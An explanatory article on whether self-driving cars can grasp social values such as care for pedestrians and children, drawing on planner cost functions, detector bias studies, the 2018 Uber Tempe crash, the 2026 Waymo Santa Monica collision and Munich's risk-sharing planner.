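# Can a robot or self-driving car understand social values such as care for pedestrians and children?

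## What the question asks and how a self-driving car decides

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver's attention. Cars with such systems carry passengers on public streets in the United States, among pedestrians, cyclists and schoolchildren. Engineers build them to give those people room. Some researchers describe this behaviour as social sensitivity or even moral reasoning, while others see a machine that minimises a number. The disagreement is partly about how the software works and partly about what words such as "understand" and "care" require.

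NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, counts a system as automated driving if it can do all of the driving on a sustained basis. That covers Levels 3 to 5 on the scale published by the engineering body SAE International; driver-assistance features fall below Level 3. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, which require such systems to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

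A vulnerable road user is a person in traffic without a protective vehicle body. European Union law applies the term to non-motorised road users, especially cyclists and pedestrians, and to riders of powered two-wheelers. EGUM, an expert group that advises the European Commission on urban mobility, thinks a better definition would also include people using light electric and micromobility devices, such as e-scooters. Children, older people and disabled people are often mentioned separately among vulnerable road users.

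### Five claims about one street

A child stands on the kerb beside a parked van. A self-driving car comes up the street at 25 mph, slows to 15 mph as it nears the van, passes it, and speeds up again. An onlooker could describe this in at least five ways, each crediting the car with more than the last.

The weakest claim is that the car behaved protectively. Slowing down is enough to make this true, even if the car had slowed for a speed bump stored in its map.

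A stronger claim is that the car encodes a priority, meaning that its behaviour reliably favours the child's safety because somebody built or trained it to. An engineer can test this by changing the scene, for example by replacing the child with a litter bin to see whether the car still slows, or by repeating the test in rain or at dusk.

A still stronger claim is that the car responds to the reasons behind the priority. Drivers take care around children because children are small enough to disappear behind a bonnet, move suddenly and judge speed badly. A car that responded to those facts would slow less for a child behind a high fence and more for an adult swaying at the kerb. A car trained only to slow for small human shapes would get both cases wrong, but the onlooker beside the van could not tell the two cars apart.

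If the car understands the priority, it grasps why the child's safety matters. People show this understanding by explaining the reason and applying it to cases they weren't prepared for, though philosophers disagree about what the understanding consists of. The last claim, that the car feels for the child, also has separate parts, because working out what someone else feels, sharing that feeling and being moved to help are different capacities.

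The claims are ordered by how much each attributes to the machine, and a later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, a parent who is driving may feel a great deal for the child and still pass the van too fast.

Engineers usually claim that their machines have protective behaviour and an encoded priority. Waymo's description of a crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, which resembled the scene by the van, is typical. The fullest public account is the federal accident investigators' preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 in the morning, a nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing near her school and ran across the road through the gap between that car and a large SUV stopped ahead of it. An empty Waymo car, travelling the other way at 17 mph, braked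 and struck her. She reported minor injuries. The Waymo was a Level 4 vehicle, which means it handles all the driving and its own failures, but only in set areas or conditions.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as she began to emerge, braked hard, and hit her at under 6 mph. The company adds that its own peer-reviewed model predicts a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the difference is large, because energy rises with the square of speed and a car at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. Waymo describes only the car's behaviour and does not say that it understood anything about children or was concerned for this one. The act that looked most like concern was the call to 911, which a human remote assistance agent in Michigan made, according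 to the NTSB.

"Empathy" is at the other end of the scale. Saying that a car has empathy suggests that it feels something for the child, or at least understands what a collision would mean to her, and braking figures cannot establish either.

### One decision cycle

A self-driving car repeats a short cycle many times a second. In the classic design, a separate piece of software handles each stage of the cycle and passes its results to the next.

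The car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record images, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) measure distance, and software merges the readings into one picture. Another program then draws a box around the figure by the van and attaches a position, a velocity, and a label with a degree of confidence, perhaps "pedestrian, 0.93". A prediction program estimates where each boxed object will go over the next few seconds. For the child, it might give one probability that she stays on the kerb and another that she steps out.

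The planner uses these forecasts to compare possible paths and speeds. It scores each candidate with a cost function, a formula that adds up things the designers want to avoid, such as risk to people, broken traffic rules, harsh braking and lost time. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest total. A controller turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats with fresh sensor data. The new UN rules leave the choice of destination and route outside the driving task, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vendor AUTOCRYPT.

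Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, described the mathematics that she thought self-driving cars would most likely use, a "partially observed Markov decision process". The world is in one of several states, S = {s1, …, sn}, and the car can choose from a set of actions, A = {a1, …, ak}. Each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. Sensors have limited range, vans block the view and processing takes time, so the system cannot determine for certain which state the world is in. Instead, it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it with every observation. A policy is a rule that maps beliefs to actions. The best policy has the highest expected reward over the whole sequence of decisions, with later rewards discounted and penalties counted as negative rewards. Engineers often cannot compute an exact solution, so they approximate, and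 Roff notes that an approximation does not guarantee the best action.

This simplified example uses invented numbers to show where a social value enters the car's decision. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its expected harm. Suppose the designers also add a penalty of 0.02 for each second of delay.

| Action near the van | Collision probability | Harm if it happens | Risk | Delay | Total cost |
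|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 25 mph | 0.0002 | 600 | 0.12 | 0 s | 0.12 |
| Slow to 15 mph | 0.00005 | 200 | 0.01 | 2 s | 0.05 |
| Stop and wait | 0 | – | 0 | 8 s | 0.16 |

The planner slows down. If the designers raise the penalty for each second of delay to 0.1, slowing down has a total penalty of 0.21, so the car holds its speed. If they cut the penalty per second to 0.001, stopping has the lowest total. The sensors, forecasts and formula are the same in all three cases, and only the rate at which the designers trade a child's risk against a passenger's time changes. That rate is the closest this design comes to a view about how much the child matters. Designers can also multiply the risk to one category of road user by a social weight, as in a "socially sensitive" planner from 2025.

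### When one network does the work

Developers can replace any of these stages with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers tuned on examples. Many keep the stages and train a network for each. A more radical design uses one network to turn sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking. The network may learn by imitating recordings of human driving, or by driving in simulation, where a reward signal scores the results. In mixed designs, a network proposes a path and a conventional program checks it for collisions.

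With a hand-written cost function, an inspector can see how much weight a second of delay carries, ask who chose that weight and change it. A single network may slow beside the van just as reliably, but nobody wrote the trade-off down. Its tendency to slow is spread across the network's numbers and came from whatever the training examples had in common. An engineer can still gather evidence about this tendency by measuring it in altered scenes, or by looking inside the network for patterns that track the presence of a child. But the measurements cover only the scenes somebody thought to try, and Roff warns that something quite new may lead a learned system to act in ways its makers did not foresee.

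Another problem with imitation is that people do not treat pedestrians equally. In The Conversation, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars drove past black pedestrians as past white ones, and black pedestrians waited a third longer to cross. A network that copied such drivers well could also copy this habit, and no one would find it by reading the code.

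### Everyday risk and the unavoidable collision

Public argument about the ethics of self-driving cars has centred on a different case, in which the car cannot brake in time and must hit either five people ahead or one person on the pavement. This is an unavoidable-collision dilemma, in which every available action hurts someone and the choice of action determines who. It comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one.

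Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, points out that heavy vehicles at speed cannot always stop in time, and that human reactions are often too slow for the car to hand over control. Some crashes will leave the car with several options that endanger different people, so choosing how to program it is an ethical choice. He compares not planning for these cases to sending the Titanic out without lifeboats because she was thought unsinkable.

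He is nonetheless wary of taking much guidance from trolley cases. He and Jilles Smids argue that the cases leave out nearly every fact that might matter and set aside who is legally and morally responsible. The cases also stipulate what each action will cause, whereas a programmer has only probabilities and must write rules for situations nobody has seen yet. Roff adds an objection based on how machines learn. A learning system needs many trials and a definition of success. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, for example, let a drone crash more than 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. To train a car on dilemmas, engineers would have to stage them repeatedly and tell the system which victim was the right one, even though people disagree about that.

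Defenders of the thought experiments propose a more limited use for them. Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, thinks they isolate questions such as whether the number of people harmed matters and whether killing is worse than letting die. Noah Goodall, in Nyholm's summary, wants the field to turn to risk management but would keep the dilemmas as a stress test for proposed rules. That is a reasonable use, but it gives a designer little help in choosing a speed for the street with the van.

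Most of the choices that affect pedestrians are everyday ones like how to pass a cyclist. Giving the cyclist half a metre more room puts the car half a metre nearer to oncoming traffic, which moves some risk from the rider to the people in the cars. Passing more slowly lowers the harm for everyone but makes the passenger's trip longer. A car makes such choices all day, nearly always without a collision, and every car with the same software makes them the same way. In The Conversation, the Stanford philosopher describes this as "Algorithms become policy." He found that the engineers spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, though he had expected them to talk about whose life to save. Any car moving faster than walking pace, he observes, will be unable to avoid some children who run out at the last second, so choosing a speed means accepting some of that risk on the child's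 behalf.

The Santa Monica crash fits this description. No account of it mentions a second potential victim or a choice between people. By the time the girl appeared, the car could only brake hard, and Waymo bases its defense on how well it did so. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation, raises the earlier question of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the drop-off hour and the young pedestrians nearby. The car was going 17 mph where the limit was 25, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Whether 17 mph was slow enough beside a queue of cars letting out children is a question about everyday risk, and the planner had chosen that speed before there was any child to detect. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

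### Moor's kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor describes four kinds of ethical agent. Ethical impact agents are any machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety, such as a cockpit alarm that warns a pilot that the plane is too close to the ground. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information, work out what to do in varied situations and resolve conflicts between principles. Moor says explicit agents act from ethics, while implicit agents merely act according to it. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the main example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

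A car that brakes for any obstacle is an implicit ethical agent. The cost function in the van example is harder to classify. It resolves a conflict between the child's safety and the passenger's time, and the result changes with the facts. But the people who chose how much weight to give a second of delay did the ethical thinking, and the planner cannot evaluate whether that weight is right. That puts it nearer the implicit end. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference may sometimes be only one of degree. He thought the best evidence of competence would be a machine's justifications for its decisions, and a planner that outputs a path and a number gives none. A language-model driver, built on a model trained on text and images, at least produces sentences that people can assess.

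Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker agents are not agents at all. The disagreement is partly about the word "agent". Moor borrows Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a complex system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. People say that a word processor "believes" a word is misspelt, and this helps them predict what the program will do whether or not it believes anything. Saying "the car knows the child is there" can be useful in the same way, but that usefulness isn't evidence either way about whether the car understands.

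Moor did not think a machine would need feelings to be an explicit ethical agent. He conceded that a robot without empathy might overlook what people need. He suggested giving it a theory of human needs and a list of outward signs to watch for, so that it could infer what people recognize partly by feeling. For the child by the van, the signs would be where she is looking, how she is standing, and whether an adult is holding her hand.

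## Detecting vulnerable people and anticipating what they will do

A planner that gives priority to children still depends on other programs to recognize them and predict their movements. In the example of the child by the van, suppose the designers give children priority by multiplying the risk to her by a social weight. The penalty for endangering her is then w × p × h, where w is the weight, p is the collision probability and h is the harm. If the prediction program wrongly forecasts that she will stay clear of the car, p is zero, so the penalty is zero whether w is 1 or 1,000. If the detection program labels her a parked vehicle, the planner applies the weight for parked vehicles instead of the one for children.

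### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a multi-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The system kept tracking something at her position until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

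The car's own data show how the label and the forecast changed:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
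| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The label mattered because the prediction program gave each object a goal typical of its kind. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. The program combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to forecast its path, but it ignored those positions whenever the label changed. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the program assumed that it would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking steadily across the lanes. Her positions over a few seconds would have shown this, but the software kept discarding them.

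The right label might not have been enough either, because the program gave pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. The program could still project a crossing from someone's measured speed, but only if it had kept detecting that person and labelling them as a pedestrian. Beside the crash site, the strip between the two carriageways had a decorative brick layout that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling people not to cross. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators for such crossings but had not built them into the prediction program.

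With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer to the right of Herzberg, whom it had classified as a stationary object. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. The system then registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the system was designed to hold back the brakes for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, but it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer at the last moment. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

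Uber told the NTSB that it held back the brakes because it was worried about false alarms. Engineers face some version of this choice with every detection system, because they have to decide how much confidence in a detection the car needs before it reacts. With a low threshold, the car reacts to more real people but also to more shadows and plastic bags, and braking hard for a shadow endangers its passengers and the driver behind. Engineers who set the threshold are therefore deciding, before the planner compares any paths, how bad it is to miss a pedestrian compared with stopping for nothing.

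The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system under development, but it objected that Uber had removed other protections as well. Uber had turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, to avoid possible radar interference. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later re-created the crash on a closed track with a standard Volvo of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The factory braking would probably have protected Herzberg better than the Uber system that replaced it, even though it could not have driven the route by itself.

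After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The company also phased out the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's own estimate that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is plausible because the radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The changes to tracking and prediction made the planner more likely to take a pedestrian into account, without increasing the weight it gave to pedestrians.

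The NTSB also found that Herzberg's crossing was unsafe and illegal, and that drug use had possibly affected her perception and judgment. If anything, this makes the software's failure to allow for such a crossing look worse. People who misjudge traffic, including young children and people who have been drinking, need the most allowance from drivers, and they get the least from software that expects pedestrians to cross only where they should.

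### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Herzberg was an unusual case, a person walking beside a bicycle, but researchers have also tested whether detectors miss some kinds of people more often than others. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the leading algorithms of the time were clearly worse at detecting children than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test. The researchers ran eight detectors from the research literature on 8,311 street images and labelled 20,115 of the people in them as adults or children.

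They measured the miss rate, the share of labelled people for whom the detector draws no matching box. A box counts as a match if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children, a gap of about 20 percentage points. All eight detectors had a significant gap, although they varied widely in quality. One of the best, Faster R-CNN, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. The worst, PRNet, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. At night, the average miss rates rose to 38% for adults and 63% for children.

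Li and colleagues suggest that size may explain the difference, because children take up less of the image and detectors tended to miss people who appeared small. A child 1.2 metres tall, standing 20 metres away, looks as tall to a camera as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. A detector that needs a figure at least that tall would detect the adult at 30 metres but the child only at 20. A car going 25 mph covers those 10 metres in 0.9 seconds. Another possible cause is that children are rare in street images. They made up only 591 of the 20,115 people whom Li and colleagues labelled, and a detector trained on similar images would have had few examples of them. Adding pictures of children to the training data would help if the cause is rarity, but would help less if it is small size.

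These figures come from detectors working on single camera images, so they don't show that a self-driving car would miss two children in five. A car takes many images each second, and one with lidar and radar has other ways to find a child. Repeated images help less than they would if each gave an independent chance of detection, because a small figure in poor light is still small and poorly lit a tenth of a second later. With independent chances, a detector that missed 44% of children would miss the same child five times in a row less than 2% of the time. The test was easier than a real street in one respect, because Li and colleagues included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. A child half hidden by a van would not have counted.

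The later version of the paper no longer supports one widely reported finding from the same project. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported that detectors were over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians than for darker-skinned ones. In the later version, detectors are on average 0.44 percentage points more accurate for darker-skinned pedestrians, and the difference is not statistically significant. They are still less accurate for children than for adults.

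More recently, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, examined how posture affects five detectors designed for pedestrians and three versions of YOLOv12, a recent general-purpose detector. They found biases against people whose legs were parallel, whose elbows were straight or who were seen from the side. People waiting at the kerb to cross often fit this description, standing with legs together and arms down, side-on to approaching cars. The study did not compare ages, so it does not show whether newer detectors have closed the gap for children.

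A car could protect children less well than adults if its detector finds them later, even when the developer has given children a high social weight in the planner. Checking the planner's code would not reveal this problem, so an engineer would have to measure how early the whole system reacts to a child and to an adult in the same place.

### Allowing for someone who is not yet visible

A better detector cannot find a child who is completely hidden behind a van. The car can only travel at a speed that would let it stop if someone appeared. Let v be the car's speed, t the delay between the moment the person comes into view and the moment the brakes take hold, and a the deceleration under braking. Let d be the distance between the car and the person's path when the person comes into view. The car covers a distance of vt before it starts to slow and v²/2a while it is slowing, so it stops in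 time if:

vt + v²/2a ≤ d

Suppose a car starts braking after a delay of 0.5 seconds and slows at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, it needs about 8 metres to stop, travelling 3.8 metres before it begins to slow and another 4.1 metres while braking. At 10 mph, it needs 3.7 metres. The last column of this table uses the same assumptions to show how fast the car would be going when it reached a child who came into view 6 metres ahead.

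| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching a child 6 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3.7 m | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | 6.6 m | 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 7.9 m | 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 14.5 m | 24 mph |

Approaching at 17 mph instead of 15 mph nearly doubles the impact speed. At 25 mph, the car has hardly begun to brake when it reaches the child. Once she comes into view from behind the parked van, the planner can do little, because the hardware and the road limit how soon and how hard the car can brake. The planner has more influence earlier, when it sets the car's speed and its distance from the van. Leaving more room lets the sensors see round the van sooner.

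The Tempe crash was different because the car had enough distance to stop but incorrectly predicted Herzberg's movements. By the same formula, a car travelling at 44 mph with this delay and braking needs about 38 metres to stop. Herzberg was more than 100 metres away when the radar first detected her.

A planner can apply the condition by placing an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of every area its sensors cannot see. A car that did this strictly would be very slow. If a child could step out 1 metre ahead, the highest safe speed would be under 4 mph, and many streets have parked cars along their whole length. Designers therefore have to estimate how likely it is that someone is hidden there and about to step out, which depends on social facts. A row of parked cars outside a warehouse at midnight probably hides nobody, but a row outside a school at half past eight contains children who are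 about to open the doors.

Sensors outside the car are another solution. In *CarlaNCAP*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) simulated dangerous encounters with vulnerable road users, based on scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme. A car that relied on its own sensors avoided 33% of the accidents. When it also received data from sensors on infrastructure such as traffic lights and lamp posts, it avoided up to 100%. These figures are not rates for ordinary driving, because the researchers chose safety-critical scenarios. The improvement came from a better view of the street, which increases d, and required no change in how much the car's planner valued a pedestrian.

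### The collision in Santa Monica

The Santa Monica collision of January 23, 2026, was a case of this kind. Waymo says the car detected the girl at once and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph in its preliminary report but gives no impact speed, so the lower figure comes only from Waymo.

If Waymo's figures are right, a slightly lower speed would probably have prevented the collision. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its initial speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the square is only 225, so the car would have stopped before reaching the girl. This holds for any steady rate of braking and any delay before braking, as long as both are the same in the two cases and the girl comes into view at the same distance. She had come from the car's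 left and was near its right headlight when it struck her, so she might also have got across before a slower car arrived, even if it didn't stop.

The school zone that the car had just left also had a 15 mph limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car likely broke that limit, since it was going 17 mph moments after leaving the zone. That is possible, but the NTSB has not said so. The car had turned out of a junction shortly before, and a car accelerating normally can go from 15 to 17 mph within a few metres.

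Waymo's defence rests on its prediction that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A model that predicts this has to specify when the driver notices the hazard, how long they take to react and how hard they brake. As a rough estimate, if the human and the car both brake at 7 m/s² from 17 mph, the human would have to start braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car to hit her at 14 mph instead of the car's 6 mph. That delay is plausible, because a human driver has to move a foot from one pedal to another.

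But the comparison starts when the girl appeared, with the car already going 17 mph, and leaves out how fast an attentive person would have been driving beside a line of cars outside a school. A parent who knew the street might have passed at 10 mph and stopped well short of her. Many other people would have been going faster than the Waymo. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies automated vehicles, noted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that a collision at a higher speed would have been much more severe. Whether the car did better than a human therefore depends on which human driver it is compared with, and the approach speed assumed for that driver may affect the answer more than the 0.3 seconds does.

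The NTSB made its own comparison with a human driver after the Tempe crash, and it shows how much these models depend on assumptions about where people look. The investigators accepted that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg when the radar did, because the car was on a bend, where drivers do not usually look beyond their lanes. Once the road straightened, she would have been in a normal driver's view. They concluded that, at the car's actual speed, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The comparison counted heavily against both the automated system and its operator.

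NHTSA's question about whether the car in Santa Monica was appropriately cautious covers how it drove before the girl appeared, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. NHTSA's notice lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The car had also just let out a passenger in front of the school, which was more direct evidence of where it was. The accounts differ on one detail that affects how predictable the danger was. In its notice, written five days after the crash, NHTSA said the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, working from video, describes an SUV waiting in a queue at a stop sign. A queue at drop-off time is a stronger warning than a single double-parked car, because a door might open on any car in the queue.

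Police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may matter for legal responsibility, but it matters less for how cautiously a car should drive, since the reason to slow down near a school is that children do not reliably use the crosswalk.

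Neither agency has explained why the car was going 17 mph. The planner may have slowed it because of the school, the hour or the narrow gap beside the queue, or the car may still have been speeding up after the turn. The NTSB's preliminary report leaves the cause open, and later coverage has not added a finding. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, which is mainly about a separate inquiry, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no result.

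### What injury rates can show

A single collision is little evidence of how safe a fleet is. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human-driven cars, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. If that is roughly right, the benefit is large and would outweigh much of the criticism of individual crashes. But the figure is the company's own, and it counts serious injuries to everyone, including people inside cars, so it doesn't show how well the cars protect pedestrians and cyclists. A fleet could have a low total by avoiding crashes between vehicles at junctions while doing only slightly better than human drivers around pedestrians.

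A figure for pedestrians alone would require more miles of driving data, because pedestrian injuries are rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers injure one pedestrian per million miles on certain streets, and a self-driving fleet injures two in ten million miles on the same streets. Human drivers would have injured ten over that distance, so the reduction is 80%. But two is a small number, and chance could easily have made it one or five. The standard 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 28% to 98%. Reports that give only the percentage omit this uncertainty.

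The human comparison group can also distort the result. Human averages include drunk drivers, bad weather and roads where the fleet does not operate, which can make the automated cars look safer by comparison. Companies have to report crashes involving their automated cars to NHTSA, as Waymo did after Santa Monica, but many minor crashes between human drivers are never recorded, which can make human drivers look safer than they are. Miles are also an imperfect measure of exposure to children, because a fleet that seldom drove past schools at drop-off time would hit few children regardless of how its planner behaved there.

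Good data on all these points would establish that the cars behave protectively. If the low injury rate held across cities, seasons and times of day, it would also be evidence that the cars encode a priority for people on foot, since luck and easy routes would be less likely explanations. But it would not show that the cars respond to the reasons for that priority, let alone understand them, because a machine that treated a child and a rolling bin the same way could also have a very low injury rate if it reacted fast, paid constant attention and obeyed speed limits. Human drivers understand why children matter and still injure them because they are tired or looking at a phone.

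Unusual cases are more informative about this than averages. KQED reports that in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a Waymo car stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. Waymo says that he had opened the door while the car was moving and tried to leave before it stopped. The car stayed on his foot until emergency services lifted it off, although a passer-by could hear him screaming for help. Staying still after hitting someone is normally the right policy, because moving the car may make the injury worse, but here the car was pinning him. A human driver would at least have seen that the usual reason for staying still was in doubt, and could have asked him. The injury statistics include the event as one moderate foot injury, without showing how the car responded.

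An engineer could look for the same thing in advance by changing the scene in Santa Monica. A car that slows beside a queue of vehicles outside a school at 8:30 may be following a rule tied to the school's position on its map. The engineer could move the queue to a sports hall that the map does not mark as a place for children, where parents are picking up their children after a swimming competition. The danger is the same, and a driver who slows down near schools because children run out from between cars would slow down here too.

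## Writing protection for pedestrians into the planner's arithmetic

If a self-driving car uses a hand-written cost function, that formula determines how fast the car approaches a row of parked vehicles and how much room it leaves a cyclist. Some researchers have tried to write protection for vulnerable road users into the formula. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), published the mathematics and code of such a planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*.

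The aim is to share risk fairly among everyone on the road. Some risk has to remain, because a car that had to avoid all risk could not move in traffic. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

### Risk for each person on each path

The Munich planner starts each cycle by generating many possible paths for the car. For each path, it estimates the risk to every detected road user as the probability of a collision, p, times the harm the collision would cause, H.

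A neural network forecasts each road user's most likely path and a spread of less likely positions around it. The planner finds p by comparing this forecast with the space the car would occupy at each moment. Geisslinger and colleagues modelled only this uncertainty about what people will do and left out errors in detecting and locating them.

H runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm. The calculation begins with Δv, the change of speed that the collision forces on a road user. For road user A in a collision with B, it is:

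Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the speed at which the two meet, and the fraction divides the change in velocity between them according to mass. If an 1,800 kg car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) hits a 30 kg child running straight across its path at 2 metres per second, the child's velocity changes by 7.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.13.

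Another formula converts the change of speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This curve is S-shaped, so harm stays low for small changes of speed, then rises steeply and levels off near 1. The coefficient c_area depends on where the impact falls. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, once for vehicle occupants and once for pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected road users. With these coefficients, H estimates the probability that the person suffers at least a serious injury. The calculation therefore accounts for pedestrians' greater fragility through physics and injury records, before anyone has decided to give them priority.

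The harm model leaves out age, sex and quality of life, as ethics committees had asked. A frail man of eighty and an athlete of twenty get the same H in the same collision, although the older man is more likely to be badly hurt. Geisslinger and colleagues also declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Because H counts every serious or fatal injury alike, it barely changes with speed at the top of the curve, so braking there may save a pedestrian's life while hardly lowering the harm the planner calculates.

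The planner gives each person one risk value for the whole path, the highest value of p × H at any moment. Adding up the moments would count the same danger repeatedly, since the chance of hitting a cyclist now and the chance of hitting her a tenth of a second later are not independent. However, the highest value doesn't reflect how long the danger lasts. If the peak risk is the same, a car that passes close to a cyclist for half a second gets the same risk value as one that stays just as close for several seconds.

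### A limit on risk and four ways of sharing it

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner then sorts the paths into four levels. From worst to best, these are paths that the car cannot physically drive, paths that lead to a collision, paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. The planner always chooses from the best level that contains any paths, so it exceeds the risk limit only when no path stays within it. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind her would not, the car stays behind her, however much time overtaking would save.

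Among valid paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and mobility, which here means getting to the destination quickly. If no valid path is left, it ignores comfort and mobility and compares risk alone. The cost of risk is:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight that somebody has to choose. The terms measure different things:

| Term | How the planner calculates it | Effect on the choice |
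|---|---|---|
| J_B, total risk | The average of everyone's risk | Favours less risk overall |
| J_E, equality | The average gap between two people's risks, over all pairs | Favours similar risks for everyone |
| J_M, the worst-off | The largest H on the path, raised to a power γ of at least 1 | Favours a milder worst possible injury |
| J_R, responsibility | The sum of each person's risk times r, their share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1 | Makes risk to people who cause danger count for less |

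Minimising total risk is a utilitarian idea. The equality term is there because the total can be low even when one person's risk is very high. The worst-off term comes from the philosopher John Rawls' theory of justice and doesn't take into account how likely the injury is.

Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on several grounds. The planner works out where each road user could go without breaking a traffic rule, and holds them responsible for a collision outside that area. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility, because their vehicles' mass and speed create danger. A driver who could hit the car in front is also responsible for keeping a safe distance. The researchers think this is fair, and they hope it will discourage people from counting on self-driving cars to stop and stepping out in front of them.

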